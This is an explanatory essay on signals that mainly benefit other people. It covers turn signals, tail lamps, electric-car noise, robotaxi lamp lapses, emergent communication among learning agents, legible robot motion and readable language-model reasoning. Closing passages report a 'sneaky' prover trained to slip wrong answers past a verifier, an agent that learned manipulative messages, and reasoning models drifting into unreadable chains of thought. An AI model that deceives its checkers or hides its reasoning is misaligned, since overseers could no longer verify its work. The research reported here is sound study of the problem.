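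The Swedish count covers 1,791 lane changes, and only 7% of them had no signal. But cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, and most of the drivers were recruited from inside Volvo, so people in their own cars may do worse. The 33% figure for late signals also depends on how the start of a lane change is defined. Jokhio and colleagues put it at a sideways speed of 0.15 metres per second, or at 5 centimetres from the line. Cars wander within their lane at up to about that speed even when the driver means to stay in it, so some of the late signals may have been late by only a moment.

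Jokhio and colleagues estimate that a car close behind in the target lane cuts the odds of a driver not signalling, rather than signalling in time, to about a third. Each extra second of distance to that car then raises those odds by about 60%. So drivers are more likely to signal when they know somebody is there to see it. This could be consideration or self-protection, because the car behind is also the one most likely to hit them.

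Drivers can't reliably signal only when someone needs it, because they don't always know who is there, as the experiments with motorcycles at junctions showed. A turn signal is most useful to the person the driver has overlooked. Land Oberösterreich's *Aktion* (2020), a press paper from the government of Upper Austria, gives this as a reason to signal even on a road that looks empty, along with keeping up the habit.

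Drivers vary widely in how often they fail to signal. In the Swedish data, a driver whose tendency not to signal was one standard deviation above the average had about 15 times the average odds of giving no signal. Plausible values for that figure range from 5 to 66, but a minority of drivers probably accounts for most of the missing signals.

The same press paper reports the largest of these counts, in which the Austrian motoring club ÖAMTC watched nearly 60,000 drivers turn at junctions and roundabouts in 2019. Overall, 66% signalled correctly, but the figure ranged from 87% in Burgenland to 42% in neighbouring Styria, which has the same traffic law. In roundabouts, 60% signalled correctly, 33% gave no signal and 6% gave a wrong one. Signalling was rarest where a priority road bends at a junction. Drivers in Austria must signal when they follow the bend, but only about 55% did so correctly.

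In the lamp model, signalling at the bend and the roundabout benefits other people but has an own-safety benefit close to zero. To someone following a priority road, the bend feels like carrying on, and only people at the other arms of the junction need to know which way the car will go. A signal on leaving a roundabout mostly saves time for drivers waiting to enter, and the driver who gives it is already on the way out. Ignorance also explains part of the pattern, because many drivers don't know that the rule covers bends.

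Distracted drivers signal even less reliably. KFV, an Austrian road safety organisation, observed drivers leaving roundabouts and found that 60% of those who were phoning, typing, eating or drinking signalled late or not at all, compared with 39% of the others. Land Oberösterreich attributes this partly to having no free hand, but the same drivers presumably kept steering, which also takes a hand. When drivers are short of attention or a free hand, they give up signalling because they can do without it.

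### Lit in front, dark behind

Daytime running lights have made far more difference in Germany than advice has, because they need no decision from the driver. The German government has recommended lights by day since October 2005. *Monitoring of the rate of drivers using lights during daytime in Germany* (Kathmann, Johannsen and colleagues, 2022) reports roadside counts made every two years in the same six regions. In the summer counts of 2007–08, 21% of cars had lights on in full sun and 42% in dull, dry weather. As in Sweden in the 1970s, more drivers turned on their lights when their own view got worse.

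New car models in the European Union have needed daytime running lights (DRL) since February 2011. In the German summer counts of 2021–22, 75% of cars had their lights on in full sun and 81% in dull weather. In full sun, 58% of all cars were on DRL and only about 17% on ordinary headlamps, slightly below the 21% that had any lights on at the start. So nearly all the growth came from lamps that switch on automatically, and German drivers seem no more willing than before to switch on their lights by hand on a sunny day.

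Most DRL are only at the front of the car, however, so a driver who relies on them after sunset has no lights at the back. In older cars, the headlamp switch also lit the dashboard, so a driver who set off at dusk without lights soon noticed that the speedometer was unreadable. Rumar's rule of thumb, to turn on the headlamps once the dashboard needs lighting, relied on that link.

Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Motor Vehicle Safety Regulations* (2018) explains how manufacturers' design changes led drivers to leave their tail lamps off. More and more cars have dashboards that stay lit at all times. Drivers see the bright panel, assume that the other lamps are on too, and drive at dusk, through tunnels or in bad weather with dark tail lamps. On a lit street, the glow of the daytime running lights on the road ahead probably helps mislead them. The lit dashboard is there for the driver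 and the running lights for people in front, but together they removed the cue that had kept the tail lamps on for people behind.

Neither designers nor drivers intended cars to be dark at the back. The lapse also looks different from the driver's seat than a forgotten headlamp used to. Some of these drivers would switch on the lamps at once if they knew they were off, so they lack awareness of the problem rather than the motive to fix it.

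It is unclear how common these dark cars are. The Canadian government wrote of "many drivers" but gave no rate. Transport Canada (2018), the ministry responsible, calls such cars "phantom vehicles" and lists them among the most frequent concerns in letters to its vehicle-safety team. The letters show that people notice dark cars and mind them, but not how many there are, since many letters could be about the same few cars.

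RAC's *Daytime running lights on newer vehicles causing confusion for other road users* reports a survey of 2,061 members of the British motoring organisation's panel. In the survey, 62% said they saw vehicles in dull weather with lights on in front and none behind. This doesn't show how common such vehicles are, because a driver who meets hundreds of cars a day needs to see only one. The answers about people's own cars are more informative. About 51% said their cars had daytime running lights (DRL), and 8% knew about the front lights but weren't sure about the rear ones, which is roughly one in six of those with DRL. The RAC adds that some drivers may know their rear lights are off but think the weather isn't bad enough for headlamps.

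In the German counts, 49% of cars were on DRL in dull summer weather, compared with 58% in full sun. If the same kinds of car were on the road in both conditions, roughly 85% of the drivers who use DRL in sunshine still rely on them under cloud. This suggests that few drivers switch on their headlights just because it is cloudy, though relying on DRL is lawful by day and some cars light the tail lamps along with them.

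AutoTrader NZ's *Motorists switched on for darker nights on road* (2020) reports a small count made at nightfall in New Zealand. Motor Trade Association staff watched 1,063 vehicles in Wellington one evening in May, from 15 minutes before the official start of darkness to 15 minutes after. Sixteen vehicles, or 1.5%, had no lights on. With so few cases, the true share at such a time could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 2.4%. Another 19 drivers had only their parking lights on, and 17 cars had a dead headlamp. The staff had no separate category for cars with daytime running lights in front and no lights behind, so the count may have missed the problem that worried the Canadians.

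CarAdvice's *Why daytime running lights are NOT causing an increase*, an Australian opinion piece, agrees that more cars are being driven unlit at night but disputes that DRL are the cause. A simple roadside survey at dusk could settle this by comparing how often tail lamps are lit on cars with and without DRL, and on cars with and without a permanently lit dashboard.

### Engine noise, a signal that nobody designed

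Engines are noisy because they burn fuel in a rapid series of small explosions. Pedestrians learned to listen for them, and blind pedestrians came to depend on the sound. Engineers had spent decades trying to make cars quieter, with good reason, since most people who hear a car don't need the warning. The net benefit of engine noise to others, like that of a headlamp, is the value of the warning minus the nuisance.

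Electric cars have no engine noise, which was a nuisance but also warned people that a car was coming. The loss matters mainly at low speed. *New Risk Situations Related to Low Noise from Electric Vehicles* reports that tyre noise overtakes engine noise at about 30 kilometres an hour, and above that speed an electric car sounds much like any other. Hybrids, which have both an engine and an electric motor, are also quiet when they run at low speed on the motor alone.

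For a 2010 NHTSA study, *Quieter Cars and the Safety of Blind Pedestrians*, Garay-Vega, Hastings and colleagues played recordings of hybrids and ordinary cars to 48 blind or partially sighted people. The listeners took longer to detect the hybrids when the cars reversed or approached slowly, which would have left them less time before the car reached them. They detected the hybrids sooner when the cars were slowing down, because the hybrids' braking electronics gave off a distinctive sound. The listeners were waiting for a car in every trial, so distracted pedestrians would probably do worse with both kinds.

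It is less clear whether this leads to more collisions. The first American comparison, which covered 2000 to 2007, linked hybrids to twice the risk of hitting a pedestrian during slow manoeuvres such as reversing and parking. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (Wadud, 2025) reports that an update reduced the odds ratio to 1.35. A British study covering 2005 to 2008 found no difference.

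*Pedestrian safety on the road to net zero* (Edwards, Moore and Higgins, 2024) revived the worry about quiet cars with British data from 2013 to 2017. Electric and hybrid cars injured or killed 5.16 pedestrians per 100 million miles, compared with 2.40 for petrol and diesel cars. In towns the rate was about three times as high for electric and hybrid cars, but in the country there was no clear difference. One would expect this pattern if quietness were the cause, because cars go more slowly in towns and more people walk there.

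Taxis could also explain this result. Hybrids are popular with British taxi and minicab drivers, who work mostly in towns, among pedestrians. The "electric and hybrid" group also contained hardly any fully electric cars. In 2017, hybrids made up 1.23% of British cars and fully electric ones 0.12%.

Wadud separated the two, using British records from 2019 to 2023, when there were enough electric cars to study.

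| Type of car | Pedestrian casualties, 2019–23 | Per billion miles, 2014–18 | Per billion miles, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | 996 | 137 | 58 |
| Hybrid | 5,303 | 202 | 120 |
| Petrol or diesel | About 65,700 | 74 | 59 |

The rate for electric cars was 0.99 times the rate for petrol and diesel cars, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.08. For hybrids the ratio was 2.04, similar to what Edwards and colleagues had found. This counts against the theory that silence causes the collisions, because electric cars are always silent at low speed and hybrids only sometimes are, so electric cars should have had the higher rate.

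Taxis can explain at least part of the hybrids' result. Wadud points out that a hybrid taxi covers three to four times the mileage of a private car, so the estimates of hybrid mileage may be too low and the casualty rates too high. If those estimates treated every hybrid as a private car, about 40% of hybrids would have to be taxis to explain the whole doubling, which seems high. A smaller share would be enough if taxis also meet more pedestrians per mile, as they surely do.

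Other factors may have contributed to the electric cars' good result. Electric cars are newer than the average petrol car, and more of them brake automatically for pedestrians. Many also make an artificial sound at low speed, which British rules have required on new models since July 2019. Wadud thinks the sound probably helped, because the casualty rate fell by 58% for electric cars between the two five-year periods and by only 20% for petrol and diesel cars.

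The yearly figures don't support this very well. Most of the fall came between 2018 and 2020, when the rate for electric cars dropped from 132 to 57 per billion miles. Few cars on the road can have had the sound by then, because the rule applied only to new models. The number of electric cars nearly tripled between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, and most of the added cars had the sound, but the rate rose from 51 in 2021 to 58 in 2023. The earlier rates are also uncertain, because they are based on only 154 casualties in five years. The figures for hybrids fit the idea better. Their rate fell from 182 to 99 between 2019 and 2023, though taxis would also have become a smaller share of hybrids over those years as more private buyers bought them.

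People hear quiet cars later, but it is doubtful whether many more of them get hit as a result, because drivers can brake and most pedestrians can look. Blind people can't look, and there are too few of them for national casualty totals to show whether their risk has doubled. A better test would compare collisions at under 30 kilometres an hour with and without the artificial sound, but British records don't give the speed of the car. Any collision count would also leave out blind people who now wait longer at every kerb or stay at home.

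### Driving in the dark

Drivers keep their headlamps on at night because the light helps them see. In 2016, Ford showed that a car can drive itself without that help. At its proving ground in Arizona, engineers sent Fusion research cars along desert roads at night with the headlamps off. The cars' lidar sent out 2.8 million laser pulses a second, and the software located the car by matching the echoes to a detailed three-dimensional map. The engineers followed along with night-vision goggles. One engineer who rode in the car could feel it moving but saw only darkness through the window.

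Ford ran the test to show that lidar would keep working if the cameras failed, and didn't propose to sell a car that drove with its headlamps off. Leaving them off in the test wasn't neglect, because Ford had the road to itself and nobody else needed to see the car.

In April 2022, police in San Francisco stopped a driverless car for driving at night with its headlamps off. It belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors then owned. In a bystander's video, an officer walks up to the driver's window, finds nobody inside and walks away. The car then crosses the junction and stops further on with its hazard lights flashing. Cruise said the car had first yielded to the police and then moved to a safer place to stop. The police did not issue a ticket.

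Cruise said that human error had left the headlamps off and that it had fixed the problem. If that is right, leaving them off wasn't the software's decision, and the case is no evidence about its objective. It does show that the car could drive in the dark without headlamps. Because the mistake didn't hinder the driving, it could go uncorrected without either of the two routes to neglect.

A human driver might have made the same mistake, especially under street lamps, as the 16 unlit vehicles in Wellington suggest. But other people can alert a human driver. Oncoming drivers flash their headlamps, pedestrians wave, and passengers ask whether the lights are on. Most drivers realise their mistake within a few streets. A driverless car can respond to these signals only if its designers have designed it to interpret them. That night in San Francisco, the alert came through a police stop and a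 telephone call to the company.

Tesla's driving software uses cameras and no lidar, so on an unlit road it needs headlamps much as a person does. If they fail, its view gets worse, which gives the software something to react to. In a well-lit city, the cameras may work well enough without headlamps, as a person's eyes may. Robotaxis from Waymo, owned by Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, combine cameras with lidar and radar, and only the companies' engineers can measure how much losing the headlamps would affect them.

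Cameras that face the road can't show whether a car's own tail lamps are lit. In November 2022, Tesla recalled more than 321,000 cars in the United States because a software fault could leave the tail lamps dark on one or both sides. The cars' computers were wrongly detecting a fault in the lamps when the cars started up. Tesla learned of the problem from customers' complaints, mostly from outside the United States, and fixed it with a software update. People were driving these cars, but nearly all of them couldn't see the fault, as has always been true of a dead tail lamp. The scale is new, because a software fault can put out the lamps on a whole model, while bulbs burn out one at a time.

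Earlier that year, Tesla had recalled about 579,000 cars over a feature called Boombox, which let people play music or joke sounds through the car's external loudspeaker. The same loudspeaker played the pedestrian warning, and the sounds could drown it out. This case is closer to what the theory predicts than the Cruise case is, because the designers added something customers enjoyed, and it competed for a scarce resource with a signal for people who weren't customers. However, humans, not an AI system, designed the feature and chose when to use it.

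Waymo's cars have had the opposite problem of signalling too much. In August 2024, they woke people in San Francisco by honking at one another in a parking lot, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had recently programmed them to honk when another car reversed towards them at low speed, which helped them avoid minor collisions in traffic. In a lot full of Waymo cars parking themselves, they kept setting off one another's horns. Because honking protected the cars but harmed the neighbours, the cars signalled more than was good for everyone overall, as with overly bright daytime lights. Waymo changed the software after the neighbours' videos spread.

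None of these cases can show how often such lapses happen. Somebody happened to film the Cruise car, but an unlit car that nobody films could easily go unrecorded. Nobody outside the companies knows how many trips robotaxis make with all their lamps working, or with one out. American operators must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, on a form that records whether it was dark but not whether the car's own lamps were lit. Ponziani's method could supply a rate for turn signals. An observer with two tally counters could stand on a corner in San Francisco or Phoenix and count how often robotaxis and human drivers signal. Robotaxis would very likely do better than 52%, since a programmer can easily make the signal part of every lane change.

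### How often other people hit driverless cars

An operator's self-interest in keeping its cars visible depends on how often other people hit them, and here the published figures are better.

Early on, other drivers hit automated cars mostly from behind. Favarò and colleagues examined 26 crashes that companies had reported to California by early 2017, and Boggs, Wali and Khattak examined 113 in a 2020 paper. In both sets, about six in ten were rear-end collisions, usually with the automated car in front. In their first million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 20 collisions of any kind, most of them minor. In more than half, a human driver ran into a stationary Waymo car.

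A car can't do much about that by driving well. It can brake for a pedestrian who hasn't noticed it, but when it is waiting at a red light, it depends on the driver behind to see it. Tail lamps and brake lamps therefore remain useful to a driverless car that no longer needs headlamps. Suppose a robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year. At about 11 such hits per million miles, someone runs into it while it is stopped about once every two years. If each hit costs $2,000 in repairs and lost fares, and working rear lamps prevent one in twenty, the lamps save the operator about $55 a year, well above what they cost to run.

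The operator may not pay the whole $2,000, however. A driver who hits a stationary car from behind is normally at fault, and that driver's insurer pays. If the operator loses only $200, for a day off the road, the lamps are worth $5.50 a year to it, which is about what they cost. The dollar amounts and the one in twenty are guesses, but they illustrate how much the operator's interest in the lamps depends on who pays for the damage, even where hits are frequent.

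The cars in these collisions already had their lamps on, which is one reason to think that lamps prevent only a small share of such collisions. Some of the drivers behind were probably looking at a phone. Others saw the automated car but didn't expect it to stop, because it braked for something that a person would have driven past. A brake lamp comes on when the car slows, so it doesn't warn the driver behind that the car is about to slow.

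Self-interest is a weaker reason for having lights at the front of the car. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The Waymo cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Headlamps and daytime lights are supposed to prevent these collisions. If a car already avoids nearly all of them, lamps can prevent only a few more, as in the last row of the lamp table.

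A company that runs driverless cars risks more than the damage from each crash. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled to the side. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because regulators found that the company had not been open with them about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year. The case showed operators that a pedestrian's injury can also do them serious harm. That gives them a reason to keep their cars visible, but the driving software will take visibility into account only if the company designs it to.

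Waymo's record also can't show what would happen without the lamps, because its cars drive with them on. Some pedestrians in those 56.7 million miles stayed out of the way because they saw a lit car coming, so part of the safety attributed to the software came from their caution.

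## Experiments with learning agents: when signals for others appear and disappear

Waymo's cars drive with their lamps on because the company's engineers chose that. To test whether software would signal without such a decision, researchers give learning agents a way to signal and let training determine whether they use it. The usual method is *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several agents train together in a shared simulated world. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats a message in such a world as an action that affects only what other agents receive as input. It points out that textbooks on reinforcement learning have no chapter on communication because a single agent has nobody to communicate with. An agent that trains alone has no reason to learn to signal.

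Sending a message usually carries no penalty in these experiments (*c* = 0 in the lamp model), so even a slight benefit to the sender should be enough to make it send one.

### Whose reward the message raises

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only what the items were worth to itself. On each turn, an agent made a proposal, which in this version the other agent couldn't see, and sent a string of symbols that had no meaning at the start. The game ended when one agent accepted the other's latest proposal or time ran out. In some pairs, each agent earned only the value of its own share, while in others both agents earned the combined value of the two shares.

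Pairs of agents with a joint reward achieved 99% of the best possible total when they could send symbols and 95% when they couldn't communicate. Pairs with separate rewards achieved 75% with symbols and 77% without, and their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, even though sending symbols carried no penalty.

This is weaker evidence about headlamps than it looks, because a partner who learns from an honest message what a bargainer values most can demand more in exchange for it. A lit headlamp reveals no such information. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) also disputes that agents must cooperate fully before they communicate. In its experiments, communication rose in proportion to how far the agents' interests coincided. It appeared even between agents that partly competed, provided that both gained from it, and a signal that benefits only the receiver does not meet that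 condition.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) prove a related result in *The Algorithmic Advantage*. A sender observes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and sends a message, and a receiver then picks a number *y*. The receiver's payoff is −(*y* − *x*)², which is highest when *y* equals *x*. The sender's payoff is −(*y* − *x* − *b*)², which is highest when *y* exceeds *x* by *b*. The sender uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of what each message earns in each situation. If *b* is zero, the sender learns to send informative messages even when it starts with random ones. In the baseline version, any stable outcome delivers at least 98% of the benefit of complete honesty. If *b* is above zero, no outcome is stable. In simulations, the sender keeps exaggerating and the receiver keeps adjusting, but the messages remain highly informative.

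In both versions, the sender's reward depends on what the receiver does. If it didn't, every message would bring the same reward, and Q-learning could not learn to favour a clear message over a random one. The same problem would arise for a car whose reward doesn't depend on whether a cyclist sees it coming.

Agents often fail to learn to communicate even when they fully share a reward. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents that always received identical rewards. In one task, the speaker saw one handwritten digit, the listener saw another, and both earned a point if the listener named the sum. In all 50 training runs, the pairs failed to use the communication channel. In a second task, one agent could easily find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but could not reach it, while the other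 could reach it but had to search. The agents learned to communicate usefully in 28% of the runs.

Communication is hard to learn because each agent benefits from using messages only if the other does too. An untrained speaker sends random symbols, so the listener does best to ignore them. While the listener ignores them, the speaker gets no more reward for a meaningful symbol than for a random one. Eccles and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training. One favours speakers that send different messages in different situations, and the other favours listeners that act differently after different messages. Neither term specifies what a message means. With both terms, the share of successful runs rose to 100% in the first task and 94% in the second.

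This difficulty doesn't arise with a headlamp, because people already know what an approaching light means. Calvano and colleagues likewise assume a receiver that makes the best possible use of every message. Language models also start with a shared code, since they have learned from human writing. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models drew on a limited supply. When they competed hardest and couldn't talk, they overdrew it in about four rounds out of five. Talking raised their joint efficiency from 18% to 63%.

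But openness can harm the agents that practice it. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), language models chose how much to contribute to a common fund and could punish one another. When the fund multiplied contributions by 1.6, communication raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 to 128, because others exploited and punished agents that said they would cooperate. When the fund multiplied contributions by 4, communication brought the rate to 100% and raised the average payoff slightly, from 458 to 480. Agents can also learn to signal purely for their own benefit. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2021), a single self-interested agent learned to send manipulative messages that let it outperform a team of cooperative agents.

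### Testing whether anyone listens

An agent's message can carry information that no other agent uses. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what another agent does. Most earlier work had measured only positive signalling.

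Their own experiment shows why that is risky. Two agents played one-round games with payoffs drawn at random each time. Both saw the full table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted. After training, one agent's messages clearly indicated what it would do next. The agents seemed to be communicating when judged by speaker consistency, a common measure of how much a message reveals about the sender's next action.

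The researchers then trained new agents while replacing their messages with random ones before delivery. Nothing these agents sent could influence anyone, but their speaker consistency was almost the same as that of ordinary agents (0.198 against 0.202 in the smallest games). This happened because one neural network produced both the action and the message. Its inner layers had learned to sort situations by which action to take, and the messages reflected that sorting by accident. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network for its messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

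Like engine noise, these messages were a by-product that an onlooker could have learned from, and a change to the internal design removed them without affecting the agents' reward.

Lowe and colleagues test whether an agent listens by changing only the message it receives and calculating how much its choice of action shifts. They call this the *causal influence of communication*. Changing the message made practically no difference in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, because each agent could already predict the other's move from the payoff table.

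Eccles and colleagues ran a similar test on their treasure hunters and got the opposite result. After 100 steps, they overrode the finder's messages with the one symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical successful run, the other agent then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 without the interference, so it was acting on the message. Researchers applied the same logic to people in the Danish lamp trials. They also changed the signal at random and looked for a change in what happened next.

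The experiment closest to the headlight question is by Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*. They trained simulated cars that steer by lidar. Each car gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision, and the training maximised the total over all cars. At a junction, each car could send a single bit, much like a turn signal, to the car behind it. The more lidar readings the researchers deleted at random, the more closely a car's signal matched the direction it was heading.

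This fits the lamp model, in which other people gain less from a signal when they can already see well without it. But Pal and colleagues measured speaker consistency and a correlation, which both describe only the sender, and all their cars shared one network. Some of the apparent signalling could therefore have been a by-product like the one Lowe and colleagues found. The cars' sensors were also either all equally good or all equally bad. On a real street, a car that sees perfectly in the dark meets people who don't, and this experiment can't show what the car would learn to do for them.

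In another of their experiments, up to ten pedestrians crossed the road, and most cars learned to keep a safe distance. The pedestrians walked at a constant speed whatever the cars did, so no lamp or horn could have changed their behaviour. A car trained this way would have gained nothing by using one, as with simulated pedestrians who have perfect eyesight.

A code that cars invent among themselves may be useless to pedestrians. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists weak interpretability and unstable codes among the reasons the evidence for learned signalling in driving remains limited.

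### Motion that reveals its goal

A robot can also inform people by the way it moves. *Legibility* is how easily an observer can tell from an agent's behaviour or writing what it is doing and why. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legibility from predictability. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, usually the shortest path. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the start of the movement.

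Suppose that a robot's hand is reaching for one of two cups. In their model, the observer assumes that the robot prefers efficient paths, and considers how much of a detour the movement so far would be if each cup were the goal. If the hand started at *S* and has reached *Q*, and cost is simply path length, the probability of a goal *G* is approximately proportional to

*exp(−k × [distance travelled to Q + shortest distance from Q to G − shortest distance from S to G])*

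Here *k* describes how strongly the observer expects efficiency, and both cups are equally likely at the start. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal *G\**, with more weight on early moments:

*Legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt*

The weight *f(t)* is larger near the start, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early.

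In this invented example, the cups are 50 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup. The table compares three paths, each going straight to a point halfway to the cups and then straight to the goal, with *k* set to 0.2 per centimetre.

| Position at halfway | Path length | Observer's confidence in the right-hand cup at halfway |
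|---|---|---|
| 5 cm to the right (the straight path) | 51.0 cm | 68% |
| 12 cm to the right | 52.8 cm | 84% |
| 30 cm to the right | 71.1 cm | 95% |

A slight bend makes the path less than 4% longer and removes much of the observer's doubt. A robot that minimises path length will still take the straight path, because nothing in its objective offsets the extra 1.8 centimetres. Designers have to account for the observer in the objective to get the bend.

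*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found in studies with novice users that exaggerating a robot's motion made its goal clearer only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the motion confused people, and they became less confident about what the robot was doing. The formula, which rates the widest path in the table as the clearest, assumes that the observer picks the most likely goal from a fixed list. A person who sees a very strange movement may instead suspect a fault or a goal that isn't on the list. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the robot optimise legibility only within a set distance from the expected path.

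Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a task that people and robots did together, and that people trusted the robot more and felt more comfortable. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested robots that help a person steer towards a goal. When the robot's movements revealed which goal it had inferred, the user handed over control earlier and needed 27% less effort. But these observers were the robots' own users or partners, and a company has a stronger commercial reason to make its robot clear to them than to a stranger in a corridor.

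*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) looks at people who meet a robot in a hallway. As its title indicates, the effect of legible motion depends on which intention the robot expresses, such as its destination or the side it will pass on, and on whether the person is distracted. Distraction limits this kind of signal because a person must already be watching the robot to learn anything from a bend in its path. A lamp can also attract the attention of somebody who isn't watching.

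The robot also needs to know what the observer expects. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes finding the cost function each observer has in mind as a key challenge. If a bystander expects the robot to keep close to the wall, a bend in its path meant to show its destination may look like a swerve to avoid something.

### Adding other people to the objective

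A designer who uses the legibility formula has already decided that people need to know where the hand is going. More general methods try to protect whatever other people need without listing it in advance.

*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, starts from a list of things that other people may want to do after the agent has finished, with a probability for each. For every item on the list, the designers estimate a function *V(s)*, the reward that a person with that aim can expect if the agent leaves the world in state *s*. They then add the average of these values to the agent's own reward at the end of its task:

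*Total = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)*

The agent is entirely self-centred when α₂ is zero, and a larger α₂ makes it more considerate. Suppose that a robot has borrowed a ladder from a shared shed. Returning it takes 1 point off the robot's reward. The next person has a one in four chance of needing the ladder, and loses 8 points if they need it and can't find it. Returning it is therefore worth 2 points to other people on average. If α₁ is 1, the robot returns the ladder whenever α₂ is above one half, without its designers having to write a rule about ladders.

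The agents had to know who might come next, what those people would want and how they would go about it. Averaging across those people also gives little weight to unusual needs. If one pedestrian in a thousand is blind and depends on an artificial engine sound, the sound raises the average very little. Judging each outcome by the person it leaves worst off would protect her, but it could also let even a slight need of one person outweigh a large nuisance to everyone else.

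For signals, *V* also has to reflect what people know. Klassen and colleagues' remedy for epistemic side effects (unplanned changes to what others know or believe) keeps the same basic formula but calculates *V* for a person who acts on what they can observe. Designers therefore have to model what other people perceive as well as what they want. The kitchen robot that knocked over the warning sign failed because its model assumed the human had perfect sight. A model good enough for the road would have to account for drivers who look straight at a motorcycle and don't register it.

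Tong and colleagues' agent estimates how good or bad someone else's situation is from the value that situation had when the agent was in it, rather than from a model of the other person. In the layout where an agent with only its own task never made the detour to free a trapped person, adding this estimate raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. The method works because the agent can also get trapped during training, which Tong and colleagues describe as the basis of its empathy.

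An agent's own experience is the wrong source of information about how much headlamps help others. A car that steers by laser has never had trouble in the dark, so based on its own experience it would value a lit street at zero, and the method would apply that same value to the pedestrian.

Tong and colleagues also tested a penalty for lasting changes to the environment. Used alone, the penalty almost always kept the agent from breaking the container that held the person, even when the container blocked the agent's path. Rescues in that layout fell from 98.7% to 0.3%. A penalty on change can therefore discourage an agent from helping someone who was already in trouble when the agent arrived.

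Another method relies on people to report harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that learns from feedback which of its actions have bad side effects, then avoids those effects as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of its own performance, called the *slack*. If driving with the lamps on lowers a car's performance by 1 point, a slack of 1 is enough to keep them lit, provided somebody has told the car that driving with them off is harmful. The method doesn't require a theory of what pedestrians want or know. But a pedestrian who never noticed the car can't report it, and one who did may not know whom to tell. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit safety-critical effects, because the agent's own task still takes priority.

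So far the evidence for *Be Considerate*, the epistemic remedy and Tong's method comes from small simulated worlds. The results show that an agent can learn to look after others when its designers give it the right facts about them or let it experience those facts. For a specific, well-known signal such as a headlamp, wiring the lamp to the motor is much easier. The general methods would be more useful for signals that nobody has thought to list.

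### Writing that other people can check

Language models produce another kind of signal when they write out how they reached an answer. The written steps help the model because each word becomes part of the input for the next. They also let a reader check the result.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to solve grade-school math problems. When the training rewarded only correct final answers, the models solved more problems, but their solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time to check the solutions made nearly twice as many errors on those from the most heavily trained models as on those from less heavily trained ones.

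The remedy was to add a small model, the verifier, that learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated. Over successive rounds, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, even though a model had done the checking during training. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. It corresponds to *c* in the lamp model, and here it is substantial.

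Newer models have shown the same tendency on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early case. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning in the right format. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning more readable, and DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the result.

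*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 reasoning models. Many of those trained by reinforcement learning drifted into text that neither people nor other models could follow, especially on harder questions, though Anthropic's Claude models were an exception. The models then returned to readable prose for their final answers. The theory would predict this contrast, because readability should last where the reward depends on it. Users read the final answer, and companies train models to give answers that users like.

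When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable text was of some use. But among repeated attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be right. The model seems to use the unreadable text without benefiting from the fact that it is unreadable. If so, developers may be able to make the reasoning readable with little loss of performance, as DeepSeek's experience also suggests. Developers read this reasoning to supervise their models, so oversight would be harder if it became unreadable.

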